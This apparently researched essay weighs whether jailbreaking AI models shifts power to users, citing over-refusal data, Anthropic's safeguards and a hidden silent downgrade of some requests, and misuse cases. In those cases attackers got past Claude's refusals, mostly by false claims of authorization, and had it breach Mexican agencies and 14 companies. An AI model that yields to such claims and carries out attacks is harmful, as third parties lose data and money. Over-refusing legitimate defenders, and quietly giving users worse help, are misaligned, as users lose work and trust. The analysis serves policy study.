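# Does the jailbreakability of AI models shift power from developers to users?

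## What an AI jailbreak is, and what it would mean for power to shift

An AI jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do something its developer has tried to prevent. The term comes from smartphones, which owners "jailbreak" to remove the maker's software limits. The large language models behind chatbots and AI agents can produce malicious code or advice on building weapons, and the companies that sell them try to block such uses while allowing others. Users have been getting around these limits, and developers have been repairing them, for as long as the public has had chatbots. People disagree about whether this contest shifts any lasting power from the companies to their customers. The answer depends on what "power" means and on who controls the model after its release.

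### How a developer limits a model

A safeguard is any measure that limits what a model does for its users, and developers usually combine several. They start by training the model on many examples of requests it should decline, until it declines similar ones too. This makes the model likely, but not certain, to refuse harmful requests. According to TDWI's *What Is Jailbreaking?*, an explainer from an education company for data professionals, a finite set of training examples can't cover the unlimited range of possible requests, so some harmful requests will always look unlike anything the model learned to decline.

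Developers therefore add classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that seem dangerous. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026 and withdrawn for some weeks after a reported jailbreak, had two stages of checking. SC Media reported that a first screen checks the model's internal activity for signs of misuse, and a classifier then makes the final decision about anything flagged.

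Other safeguards work more slowly. Developers review stored conversations for patterns of misuse and close the accounts of people they catch. Their terms of use forbid certain activities, which gives them grounds for a ban but does not stop users from making forbidden requests. Anthropic also lists access controls among its safeguards, which are rules about who may use a given model.

Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5 described the model's cybersecurity safeguards as extremely difficult, but not impossible, to break. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that full robustness against jailbreaks is probably out of reach for any AI model. The company says it aims instead to make a successful jailbreak require substantial resources, and to find the serious ones before criminals do.

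### Why harmless requests get blocked

Classifiers let some harmful requests through and block some harmless ones, so a developer has to choose which error it prefers. If it sets the blocking threshold exactly where requests become harmful, some harmful requests will get through by mistake. Anthropic sets the threshold well within the range of harmless requests and calls the gap a "safety margin". For Fable 5, it made this margin much wider than in any earlier launch, knowing that the classifiers would then block many reasonable requests.

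Blocking a harmless request is usually called over-refusal. Sometimes the model or classifier makes an error, and sometimes it blocks the request because of a policy of keeping a safety margin.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI models refuse legitimate cybersecurity requests. It used 2,390 such requests, which student teams had made during a cyber defence competition while professional attackers tried to break into the networks they were guarding. The models refused 12.2% of all the requests and 43.8% of those about system hardening, the work of closing off a computer's weak points. When students said they had permission, the models refused 21.8% of requests, compared with 11.6% of the others, possibly because attackers make the same claim.

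The models in that study date from 2024, and developers can choose to change the rates. In Anthropic's early tests, Fable 5.2, the November 2026 version, blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting*. The company says the safeguards are as robust as before. Users who had found Fable 5.1 too strict therefore got more out of Fable 5.2 without jailbreaking it.

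### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of blocked behaviour. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, defines a universal jailbreak as a reusable technique that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as biological or cyber attacks. All the models discussed here can be jailbroken in some way, but they differ widely in how much FAR.AI estimates an attacker using its toolkit would spend to find a universal jailbreak. The estimate for Grok 4.5 was $58. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding any that might exist would cost more than $14,000.

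A user who gets an answer to a question inside the safety margin has beaten the classifier but obtained nothing dangerous. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. It counts as a jailbreak under the plain definition above, because the company meant to block the request and the user got the answer anyway. It may even be the most informative kind for a question about power, since the user has overruled the developer without endangering anybody. Developers and jailbreakers do not always agree on what counts as a jailbreak. When an AI hacker announced a jailbreak of Fable 5 soon after its launch, Anthropic answered that it was not a real one, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

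How much a jailbreak matters also depends on what attackers can already do with other tools. On the severity scale that Anthropic has drafted with other companies, a technique scores zero if it takes an attacker no further than existing tools would. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. It would have been serious if a jailbroken model had found the flaw before anyone else could, but finding it today would score zero because every security scanner detects it.

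Jailbreaking is easy to confuse with prompt injection, and TDWI's explainer classifies it as a type of prompt injection. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in something that another person's AI will read, such as a web page or an email, and the AI follows them. For example, if someone asks an assistant to sort her inbox, a stranger's message could make it forward her files. The two attacks can exploit similar weaknesses, but a jailbreaker works against the developer's rules on her own behalf. Prompt injection does not shift power to users, because it makes them lose control of a tool they were relying on.

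### Who holds the model

A hosted model runs on computers controlled by its developer or a partner, and users reach it over the internet. The developer can log what they ask. If it learns of a jailbreak, it can train a classifier against it, ban the user's account, or withdraw the model.

Anyone with the hardware can download an open-weight model's "weights" (the numbers that training produces), run them and alter them. The downloaded model keeps its tendency to refuse, but the user can run it without the developer's classifiers, monitoring or bans. Further training can also remove the refusals. FAR.AI reports in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that its researchers removed safeguards this way from both open-weight and proprietary models. A developer can attach a licence to the weights and can keep its next model to itself, but it cannot patch or recall a copy that someone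 has downloaded, so nearly all of its influence comes before release.

### What power over a model consists of

Power over a model is the ability to decide what it does, for whom, and for how long. The developer of a hosted model normally decides all three. Anthropic, for example, sorts cybersecurity work into four categories, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to benign ones such as debugging, and reserves the right to change what its classifiers block. It also decides who gets which version of a model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards, but organisations must apply to use Mythos. OpenAI also vets users of its security models. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the result as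 a new power centre, in which two companies help determine which defenders get the best tools.

A jailbreak lets a user influence the first of these decisions, what the model does, and sometimes the second, when it gives the user capabilities that the developer had reserved for others. It does not stop the owner of a hosted model from shutting it down.

Power that developers lose could go to any of four groups. Ordinary users type a request and accept the model's response. Skilled users, who include researchers, hobbyists and criminals, can find a bypass or adapt one. Third parties may never use the model but still be harmed by someone who does, like hospital patients whose records an attacker has locked. Governments can order a developer to restrict a model, or help decide who may use it. A gain for skilled users or governments is therefore not necessarily a gain for users in general.

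Three tests, made for this question rather than borrowed from the literature, help to tell a real shift from a passing nuisance.

The test of duration is whether users keep the ability when the developer wants to take it away. A technique that works only until the next update lets users escape a rule, but the developer still makes the rules. The test of reach is whether ordinary users have the ability, either because it takes no special skill or because someone has packaged it for them. The test of say is whether the ability gives users influence over the rules themselves. A customer who quietly evades a restriction leaves it in place for everyone else. But if so many people evade it that the company drops it or a legislature steps in, users have had a say.

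An ability can pass one of these tests and fail the others. The strongest claim, that jailbreaking shifts power from developers to users, is true only if the ability to jailbreak passes all of them.

### A security engineer with a blocked request

Suppose an engineer who looks after her company's servers finds a suspicious program on one of them. She asks a hosted model how the program restarts itself after she deletes it. The classifier blocks her question because an attacker writing such a program might ask almost the same thing.

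Her case is plausible. Anthropic, in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), acknowledged that its generally available models block most cybersecurity work. The German security researcher van de Meer (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, described being blocked during a session in which he had no offensive purpose. The classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger them. A blocked user may still get a response. In his case an older, weaker Claude model took over the conversation, so he lost the stronger model's extra capability. He still thought the restriction was right, and wrote that its absence would have worried him more.

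Suppose the engineer jailbreaks the model. She gets the better answer at once, and since she needs only one behaviour, a narrow jailbreak is enough. But she has to find it first, and FAR.AI's figures suggest that the difficulty varies enormously between models. The developer logs her attempts, she risks losing her account and perhaps her employer's, and the technique may stop working within a month. If she keeps it to herself, nobody at the company learns that the rule was too strict. Anthropic invites researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 for review, but a report may only lead to a patch. She has therefore gained very little lasting power and very little say over the developer's rules.

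She could instead run an open-weight model on her own hardware. The developer could not read her logs or close her account, and the model would work the same next year as it does today. It may also refuse fewer requests. Campbell and colleagues found that, in the competition data, the open-weight model refused 6.6% of requests and the strictest hosted model refused 19.5%. She would have to pay for the machines and probably settle for a less capable model, but she would decide what her copy does, for whom and for how long. Her control easily passes the test of duration. Whether it passes the test of reach is more doubtful, because most people have neither the hardware nor the patience to do this, and she still has no influence over what the makers of the strongest hosted models allow.

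Or she can ask for permission. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lets an individual on a paid plan apply for the lowest of three tiers, which covers incident response and malware analysis. She shows a government photo ID, describes her work and accepts that Anthropic retains her data. She may also have to take a live selfie. The company aims to decide within two days. Under an earlier version of the program, a researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) was blocked in the morning and approved by the afternoon.

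Approval gives her the strongest models with fewer interruptions, and more capability than she could reliably get from either of the other routes, so it is probably her best choice for this job. But it covers only her own organisation's systems, not its clients', and some blocks may remain even for permitted work. If her job were breaking into systems to test them, she could not apply as an individual, since only organisations qualify for that tier. She keeps the access only as long as Anthropic agrees, and Anthropic may narrow or withdraw it at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

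Observers draw three conclusions from situations like hers. Some hold that jailbreaking is a check on developers, because a company cannot fully impose rules that its users can break. Others hold that it mainly serves misuse, because honest users have safer ways to get what they need and people with harmful aims do not. A third group holds that developers keep control despite jailbreaks, because they run the strongest models and can patch them, ban users or withdraw access.

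## The case that jailbreaking is a check on developers

A few companies set rules for the chatbots that more than a billion people use, and not much restrains them. On this view, users' ability to break the rules is one of the few restraints. Supporters offer four arguments, which concern consent, the harm of over-refusal, how jailbreaking tests companies' claims, and how it deters stricter rules. The arguments have different premises, so a reader can accept one and reject the rest.

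### Pliny the Liberator and the hobbyists

The best-known advocate is an anonymous jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator, formerly Pliny the Prompter. VentureBeat (2024) reported that Pliny jailbroke OpenAI's GPT-4o about four hours after its launch in May 2024. Pliny told the outlet that they had started jailbreaking about nine months earlier, and that they did it partly because they "intensely dislike" being told they can't do something. They also hoped that people would learn what the models could really do and conclude that content filters were mostly futile.

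By December 2025 Pliny was making the case in more political terms, saying on a podcast, "I serve the people first," according to TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 849 transcript* (2025). They occasionally do paid testing for AI companies, but they also publish jailbreaks and system prompts, the hidden instructions a developer gives a model before the user types anything. They think information should be free, with perhaps a few exceptions.

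Pliny does not deny that models can help people do harm, but thinks that harm should be stopped in the physical world. For example, governments restrict sales of pseudoephedrine, an ingredient of methamphetamine, and Pliny thinks this does more good than training a chatbot to withhold the recipe. They add that a determined criminal who fails to jailbreak a hosted model will switch to an open-weight one and retrain it. They concede that their argument might not hold if the leading companies were so far ahead of open models that they could keep control of the dangerous capabilities. Pliny's general case against safeguards therefore depends partly on how far behind the open models are, which changes from month to month.

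A large hobbyist community has formed around Pliny. Its Discord server, which Pliny started in 2023 with a handful of friends who set each other hacking games, had about 40,000 members by late 2025, according to Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, the notes to another podcast interview. A smaller group, BT6, has 28 members, vets them for skill and integrity, and turns down work if it can't publish the data. For many of the others, jailbreaking may be mainly a pastime. In The Star's *Jailbreaking AI chatbots is tech’s new pastime* (2023), Burrell, of the research institute Data & Society, suggested that jailbreaks are a kind of warning and can also give people a sense of control over a new technology, though that feeling doesn't amount to actual control.

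### Rules made without consent

In *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, Guariglia (2026) told a congressional subcommittee that only five US companies were working at the frontier of AI in June 2026. These companies decide which questions their models will answer, which partly determines what their users can find out and write. The users did not elect them and had no part in drafting the rules. The argument from consent adds the moral premise that people have no duty to obey rules about speech and inquiry that a private company imposes on them, at least when breaking the rules hurts nobody else. Pliny objects to developers acting as "the arbiters of that which is acceptable", and thinks the problem grows as people let chatbots make more of their decisions.

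OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came close to conceding part of this case when he defended a decision to allow erotic content in ChatGPT by writing that OpenAI is "not the elected moral police of the world" (Fortune, 2025). But OpenAI still made that decision. The education writer Downes (2025), in *elder-plinius*, responded to Pliny's podcast appearance by asking whether safeguards censor users as well as the AI, and what role government, educational institutions and the public should then have.

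A rule that Anthropic attached to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is one of the best examples for this argument. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that the model would pass some requests about advanced AI development to a weaker model without telling the user. The company's reasons included national security and its terms, which protect its business by forbidding customers to build competing AI systems with its models. Anthropic expected the rule to affect only about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026), but affected users would have had no way of knowing that they were getting worse help.

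The premise about consent is mostly sound. Users do accept terms of service and can switch companies, but with so few companies at the frontier, their consent is weak. Jailbreaking does not supply the missing consent, though. A jailbreaker changes the rule only for herself, and nobody elected her either. If what she obtains could hurt a third party, that person has agreed neither to the developer's rule nor to her decision to break it. The same is true of Pliny, who publishes most techniques but withheld one in July 2026, and answered to no public body in either case.

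Pliny's point about transparency holds up better. Pliny compares a published system prompt to the ingredient list on food. Once someone extracts and publishes the hidden instructions, anyone can read them, including people who would never jailbreak a model. Pliny says that extracting the same text several times makes it likely to be genuine. But the list is incomplete, because a system prompt does not show what the model learned in training or what the classifiers block. Outsiders also learned of Fable 5's hidden rule without a jailbreak, by reading the 319-page safety document in which Anthropic had disclosed it.

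The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights nonprofit, has long sympathised with people who get round manufacturers' restrictions. On its podcast, the writer Cory Doctorow talked about people who worked out how to make HP printers accept other companies' cartridges. But EFF does not appear to have extended this view to AI safeguards. When the US government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, EFF objected that "code is speech" and that the public needs access to the best models, but that complaint was about governments rather than developers. Guariglia, an EFF analyst, went some way towards defending developers' limits by telling Congress to step in when companies insist on guardrails that the military is trying to override. Neither position rules out a right to jailbreak, but it would be wrong to cite EFF as a supporter of one. Some critics reject the comparison with device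 owners altogether. *Blind Compliance* (2026), for example, calls the jailbreakers' language of liberation misleading.

### What harmless users lose

Over-refusal gives jailbreakers a more practical argument. When a developer blocks a harmless request, the user loses something of value. If she gets around the block, she benefits without harming anyone.

Anthropic accepts much of this. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company said it had intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users. It judged that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and that such a person could pass the work off as ordinary research. The alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. So for two months, people who asked Fable 5 about symptoms or a lab result were often sent to a weaker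 model.

Pliny described an older case on the podcast. Claude's classifier was refusing harmless requests from a chemistry professor who ran a nonprofit working on AI research agents. The professor contacted Pliny on Twitter, and Pliny jailbroke the model and got him the information. Pliny is the only source for this account, but it is easy to believe given what Anthropic has said about its own safeguards.

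The professor's case also shows how limited jailbreaking is as a remedy. An expert in his field could not get past the classifier himself and had to ask one of the best jailbreakers in the world, which most people with a blocked request can't do. Users in general were helped when the developer, Anthropic, rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained it. In Anthropic's tests, the new version cut biology fallbacks, when a weaker model takes over, by about 85%.

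Professional biologists gained less, because Fable 5 still handed over questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic admitted that the model was not yet usable for drug development. The company has a verification programme for life scientists, but those who can't join or are still waiting have a legitimate grievance.

Jailbreaking a model for a harmless purpose may still leave others worse off. A chemist may know that his purpose is harmless, but the developer sees only the request. Nobody is worse off if the chemist keeps his technique to himself, but if he posts it, he also gives access to people whose purposes he doesn't know. The argument for jailbreaking is therefore good for private, narrow jailbreaks and gets weaker as a technique spreads, yet many harmless users can benefit from a technique only if it spreads.

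### Whether outsiders can check a company's claims

Because developers sell their models partly on the claim that their safeguards work, the public needs someone without that financial interest to check it. Testing whether a safeguard resists attack requires attacking it, so some people outside these companies must be free to try.

Scholars have made this case more carefully than hobbyists have. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argued that companies' terms of service and their enforcement discourage good-faith safety research as well as misuse. "Red teaming" means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. They called for a safe harbor, a promise that protects good-faith researchers from lawsuits and account bans. In a later policy brief, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) assessed seven leading developers and found that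 none offered comprehensive protection for outside research. The legal risk may be smaller than researchers fear, since the US Copyright Office has said, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, that jailbreak prompts alone do not violate the federal ban on breaking digital locks.

Authorised testing already provides much of this check on developers. Researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic partner, found the Fable 5 bypass that led the US government to act in June 2026. Anthropic then let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, test the old and new safeguards.

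However, a developer that gives permission can choose who tests, what they may look at and what they may publish. The public learned from Anthropic's own announcement that the government's researchers considered the Fable 5 safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Pliny stayed out of an Anthropic jailbreaking contest with a $30,000 bounty. The Latent Space notes mention interface bugs, failures in the judging, shifting goals and a demand that the data be made public. Pliny says that even well-known researchers with permission struggle to get versions of a model without its guardrails, which they would need in order to see what the model can do.

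Outside testers, then, mainly need independence and the right to publish, and don't particularly need to break the rules. A safe harbor could give them both, and FAR.AI's published comparison of what it costs to jailbreak different models is already the sort of information needed to check developers. This doesn't require ordinary users to be able to jailbreak models, or working techniques to circulate. Where developers offer no such protection, unauthorised testers fill a gap. Pliny said in December 2025 that they had broken every model they tried on its first day, which customers were unlikely to learn from a launch announcement.

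### Jailbreaking a suspected bot

In *Ignore All Previous Instructions*, Day, Jezierska and Woodgate (2026) of the University of Bristol propose another public use for jailbreaking, against social media accounts that look human but are language models posting propaganda. People tend to read volume and repetition as signs that many others agree, so a few operators with many bots can make a view seem widely shared. The researchers describe jailbreaking these accounts as an "emergent civic practice" that can calm political conflict.

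A user who suspects that an account is a bot replies to it in public and tries to make it drop its instructions and do something irrelevant. In the paper's example, an account that had been posting Russian propaganda about the war in Ukraine responds with a cupcake recipe. Everyone reading the thread can then see that the account is a machine and will interpret its earlier posts differently, even though nobody has deleted a post or silenced a speaker. The researchers compare this with a feature on the platform X that showed where accounts were based and revealed that several popular ones with American-sounding names were abroad. They say that if the suspected bot turns out to be a person, the only result is some confusion.

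The evidence is slight. The cupcake example comes from a widely shared screenshot that the researchers label unverified, and they did not measure whether the practice works. They leave that to future work, along with its effects on conflict and public opinion. They also say that the practice is no substitute for governance and needs backing from platforms or states to be effective at scale. As models improve, more bots will probably resist these attempts, and onlookers may then mistake those bots for humans.

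The practice also has little to do with developers, because the person who loses control is whoever runs the bot. A request for a recipe breaks none of the developer's rules, and since the model is deployed by someone other than the person making the request, the trick is closer to prompt injection than to jailbreaking. The developer may even welcome this, since OpenAI has itself reported state-backed propaganda operations that used its models. The paper makes a reasonable case that the public gains when models don't perfectly obey the people who deploy them, but that would be a check on propagandists and only incidentally on AI companies.

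### Whether the threat of bypass deters stricter rules

A company that expects users to get round a rule has less reason to impose it, because enforcement takes staff and money and a public failure is embarrassing. If this reasoning is right, developers keep their rules closer to what users will tolerate than they would if their models were unbreakable, which benefits even people who never jailbreak. Pliny came close to this argument in 2024, telling VentureBeat they hoped developers would realise guardrails were "relatively fruitless". Of the four arguments, this one has the most to do with power, because it implies that users have some influence over the rules themselves.

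There should then be cases in which a developer dropped or softened a rule because too many people were evading it, but none seems to be on record. Developers have loosened rules, but they have given other reasons. In February 2025 OpenAI published guidelines committing it to "intellectual freedom" and treating no idea as taboo from the outset, according to heise online's *Model Specs*. It also removed some of ChatGPT's warning messages, and a staff member said the aim was to reduce "gratuitous/unexplainable denials", according to AiNews' *OpenAI Removes Content Warnings from ChatGPT to Reduce Denials*. Altman defended the later decision on erotic content by appealing to the freedom of adults. Anthropic cited retraining and expert advice for its change to the biology classifier.

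Users most clearly changed a developer's mind over Fable 5's hidden rule about AI development. Researchers complained online as soon as they read about the rule. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed the reverse, that the company with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier AI work and everyone else should have access. The day after the launch, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said that users would now see every time the model handed over a request, but it kept the restriction. The critics won this change by complaining in public, and there is no sign that anyone had evaded the rule.

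The possibility of evasion had worked against users, because it contributed to a hidden safeguard and then perhaps to a broader one. Anthropic told developers, in an explanation copied on Hacker News' *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. An invisible one could be narrower and ready sooner. When the company made the safeguards visible, it warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

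Something similar happened after the Amazon researchers reported their bypass. Anthropic concluded that it exposed only routine defensive work, and that weaker models could find the same software flaws. It trained a new classifier anyway, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The government had already forced the company to respond, so the case doesn't clearly show what a developer does when left alone. But Anthropic also says it keeps a safety margin partly to absorb jailbreaks, so jailbreakers are part of the reason honest users have harmless requests flagged.

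Pliny says some companies have also adapted by training their models on Pliny's published attacks, and that those models became harder to break in a single attempt, though not for long. Pliny thinks most of the companies regard the attacks as free data. *Power at the Prompt* (2025), a master's dissertation at the University of Warwick, examined about 500 jailbreak prompts and policy documents and similarly concludes that user resistance and developers' controls grow together. It calls this resistance "counter-conduct", the philosopher Michel Foucault's term, because it works inside a system of rules and reuses its language. The dissertation is a close reading of selected texts, so it can't establish why any company changed a rule. It recommends more openness and rules that developers design with users, which would give users a say without having to jailbreak models.

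Deterrence could still exist without leaving much trace. Nobody records the rules that a company considered but never imposed, and a company that drops a rule because users have beaten it is unlikely to say so. People who get round a restriction may also be among those who complain loudest about it, which would make the effects of evasion hard to separate from those of protest. OpenAI's changes in 2025 are compatible with this kind of unspoken influence, but for now it is only a possibility. Anthropic, by contrast, has said outright that it hid one safeguard because users could probe it and tightened another because someone had got through.

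## The case that jailbreaking mainly serves misuse

Opponents of jailbreaking point out that it often harms third parties, while its defenders mostly treat it as a dispute between a user and a company. When a hacker jailbreaks a model to break into a tax office, for example, the taxpayers lose their privacy. On this view, jailbreaking does shift power, but mainly to attackers, who gain power over their victims.

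### Costs that fall on other people

The argument starts from the ordinary principle that people may take risks with what is theirs but need a good reason to put others at risk. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to get a more violent short story harms nobody, and few opponents of jailbreaking would mind if she were the only person who could do it. But a technique that works for her will probably work for a blackmailer too, and his victims can't protect themselves by choosing a stricter chatbot, because he decides which one to use. The argument therefore doesn't depend on most jailbreakers being criminals.

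Opponents add that one harmful success can outweigh many harmless ones. Suppose a technique saves 10,000 honest users an hour each and also lets one attacker steal a country's tax records. Most people would still prefer that the technique didn't work. Honest users usually gain something modest, since they can often rephrase the question, ask a weaker model or apply for permission. The possible harm has no comparable limit. Anthropic used much the same reasoning when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked.

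This argument from asymmetry must account for how likely the possible harm is. Otherwise it would be a case against every tool a criminal might use, including search engines and encryption. The only harm that should count is what the jailbreak adds to what the attacker could have done anyway. Harmless uses can also occasionally be very valuable, for example when a blocked answer would help a hospital's engineer stop an attack in progress. The best-documented cases from 2025 and 2026 are thefts, frauds and abusive images rather than mass deaths, so the most extreme version of the argument still rests on forecasts.

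The argument from scale is that a jailbreak takes almost no effort to copy, and everyone who has it can use it on the same day. Publishing a technique therefore makes it available to every attacker at once. But the developer also learns of it and can then patch a hosted model. A technique that criminals sell quietly to each other may last longer and do more damage than one that Pliny posts publicly.

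### Four cases of harm after a bypass

Between December 2025 and February 2026, a single attacker used Claude to break into Mexican government systems. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), the attacker took 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) put the number of agencies breached at nine. Claude refused at first and pointed out that some of the instructions made no sense for legitimate security work, but the attacker got around the refusals. Claude then searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and ran more than 5,000 commands in response to about 1,100 prompts.

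The evidence that this was a jailbreak is unusually good. Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, found the attacker's conversations with Claude. Anthropic investigated, banned the accounts and confirmed that the attacker had bypassed its safeguards. The extent of the damage is less certain. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had broken into its systems. Gambit also had a reason to make the case sound important, since it published the research on the day it announced $61 million in funding.

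The second case concerns sexual images of real people. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a network it calls Storm-2139, and in February 2025 it named four alleged members. Axios' *Microsoft identifies developers it says evaded AI guardrails* (2025) reports Microsoft's claim that members used stolen customer credentials to get into AI accounts, bypassed the safeguards and sold the access to others. Microsoft alleges that the network made thousands of abusive images, many of them sexually explicit, of celebrities, women and people of colour. It counts six people who built the tools and another ten who used them.

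In this case the AI itself produced the harmful images, and Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) stated that this took deliberate efforts to get past the safeguards. The claims come from the company's own investigation and civil complaint, so they are allegations rather than a court's findings. If they are right, the case fits the argument about third parties very well, because the women in the images had no contract with Microsoft and no say in what people made with its customers' stolen accounts. The sellers also gave buyers detailed instructions, so people without the sellers' skills could still benefit from them.

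EvilTokens, a fraud service that was still adding AI features in April 2026, took this further by building the jailbreak into the product. It uses language models to search stolen emails for payment details and to draft messages that imitate the victim's style, so that an employee will send money to the wrong account. Customers need no knowledge of AI and never see the jailbreak. The security company Sekoia exposed the service, and Check Point Research later described it from technical analysis and the sellers' own advertisements. Check Point's account is good evidence of how a jailbreak can spread, but it gives no number of victims, so it is weak evidence of how much harm this one did.

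In the fourth case, which became public in June 2026, an inexperienced attacker used Claude and OpenAI's Codex to break into at least 14 companies. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* reported that researchers at OALABS recovered more than 1,000 of his sessions, because he worked from a hacked server whose owner noticed and copied his files. He often gave only vague orders. Claude found the weaknesses, wrote the attack code, collected the data and later estimated what the data might sell for. When the agents resisted, he usually claimed to be doing authorised security work. The logs don't show that he made any money.

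This attacker seems to have gained abilities he would otherwise have lacked. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) argues more generally that attackers no longer need much skill to carry out sophisticated attacks. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026), which draws on hackers' exposed chat logs, is more cautious. Published by Cisco's security group, Talos, it reports that novices could build malicious tools but struggled to improve them, while experts built far more capable ones. Still, a novice can do plenty of damage with a mediocre tool. One hacker in the Talos research, apparently a novice or intermediate developer, scanned 9,180 machines and took credentials and source code from 54 systems, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

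### Harm that needed no jailbreak

A case of misuse counts against jailbreaking only if the attacker got past a safeguard. If the model helped without being jailbroken, making the same safeguards unbreakable would not have prevented the harm. The fault then lies with the developer, for permitting the request or failing to enforce its own rule.

Some of the largest recent operations may belong in this category. Bissa Scanner, a hacking platform that has run since September 2025, has been used in more than 900 confirmed compromises. Its operator used Claude to understand and fix the platform's code and to decide which stolen access was most valuable. Researchers reconstructed this from a server the operator had left exposed, and Check Point Research notes that they documented no jailbreak. One may have happened without leaving a trace, but the evidence doesn't support citing the case as an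 example of jailbreaking.

Developers' threat reports often don't show whether misuse involved a jailbreak. Anthropic describes in detail how a Russian espionage group used AI to build malware, run phishing campaigns and sort stolen data. The group targeted more than 20 organisations and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from one of them. Anthropic doesn't mention the group having to overcome a refusal. Anthropic also banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Such totals don't show how often users jailbroke a model, because a user can break a company's terms without getting round any technical safeguard.

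Lies about permission are harder to classify. Biasini found no sophisticated tricks in the logs that Talos collected. Most of the time the hackers just said they were allowed to do the work, and the model complied. A user who gets past a refusal with such a lie has jailbroken the model, however little skill that took, but the lie makes no difference if the model would have helped anyone who asked. The 14-company case probably contains both situations, since the two agents recorded only ten policy blocks in more than 1,000 sessions, and most of those blocks came when the attacker asked how to profit from stolen data.

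Campbell and colleagues found that models refused student defenders more often when the students said they had permission, which seems at odds with how easily these lies worked. Both results can be true, because the models in that study were older and a criminal who meets a refusal can keep trying until something works. But they do suggest that an unverified claim of permission is a bad way to tell defenders from attackers, since it can get attackers help and defenders refused. A developer that checks who its users are has better evidence.

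### Did surveillance requests need a jailbreak?

In a more controlled study from October 2026, *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain and a colleague at Simon Fraser University sent ChatGPT 110 requests for help with surveillance, from planning camera networks to profiling individuals and monitoring activists. Half were plain requests that an ordinary user might type, and half used jailbreak techniques from earlier research. The researchers ran the tests on the public website, without an account, between March and May 2026. Hussain read every response and judged whether it gave substantive help.

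ChatGPT gave such help for 33 of the 55 plain requests (60%) and 40 of the 55 jailbreak requests (about 73%). The 13-point difference does not measure the effect of jailbreaking, because the two sets asked for different things and one may have contained easier requests. Hussain chose this design to cover more kinds of surveillance, and warns that the rates describe these particular prompts rather than ChatGPT in general.

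Another part of the experiment comes closer to measuring what a jailbreak adds. When ChatGPT failed to help with a plain request, Hussain sent it again with a standard jailbreak text in front. This worked for 8 of the 22 remaining requests, raising the number ChatGPT helped with from 33 to 41 of 55. The jailbreak's effect may be smaller than this increase, because chatbots vary their answers and some of the eight requests might have succeeded on a second plain attempt. So for this set of requests, ChatGPT gave most of its help without any bypass, and the jailbreak text added at most a modest amount.

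Some of the plain requests were ones a stricter company might have refused, such as those for covert recording in apartments or automated monitoring of journalists. Others, such as a facial recognition system for many cameras, have both lawful and oppressive uses. ChatGPT often treated both kinds as routine engineering. It helped least often with disinformation and censorship, where it assisted with 44% of all requests.

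The study covers only one chatbot, and one person made the main judgments, although two AI models that judged the same responses agreed with her between 84.5% and 95.5% of the time. It also measures the advice ChatGPT gave, not whether anyone could build a working system from it. Still, it is strong evidence against the claim that jailbreakers are mainly to blame when chatbots help with surveillance. If OpenAI tightened its rules until the plain requests failed, more people who wanted such help would need a jailbreak. The share of misuse that depends on jailbreaking therefore rises as a developer's ordinary safeguards improve, and it may be very small when those safeguards are weak.

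### Whether attackers would use something else

Supporters of jailbreaking, including Pliny, reply that criminals have other tools. Talos watched one hacker switch to an uncensored model after a refusal, and that model finished the task. Check Point Research found that criminals on underground forums recommend running open-weight models on private machines to avoid monitoring. The OALABS researchers argue that broader refusals would hurt defenders more than attackers, since attackers can turn to older or less restrictive models.

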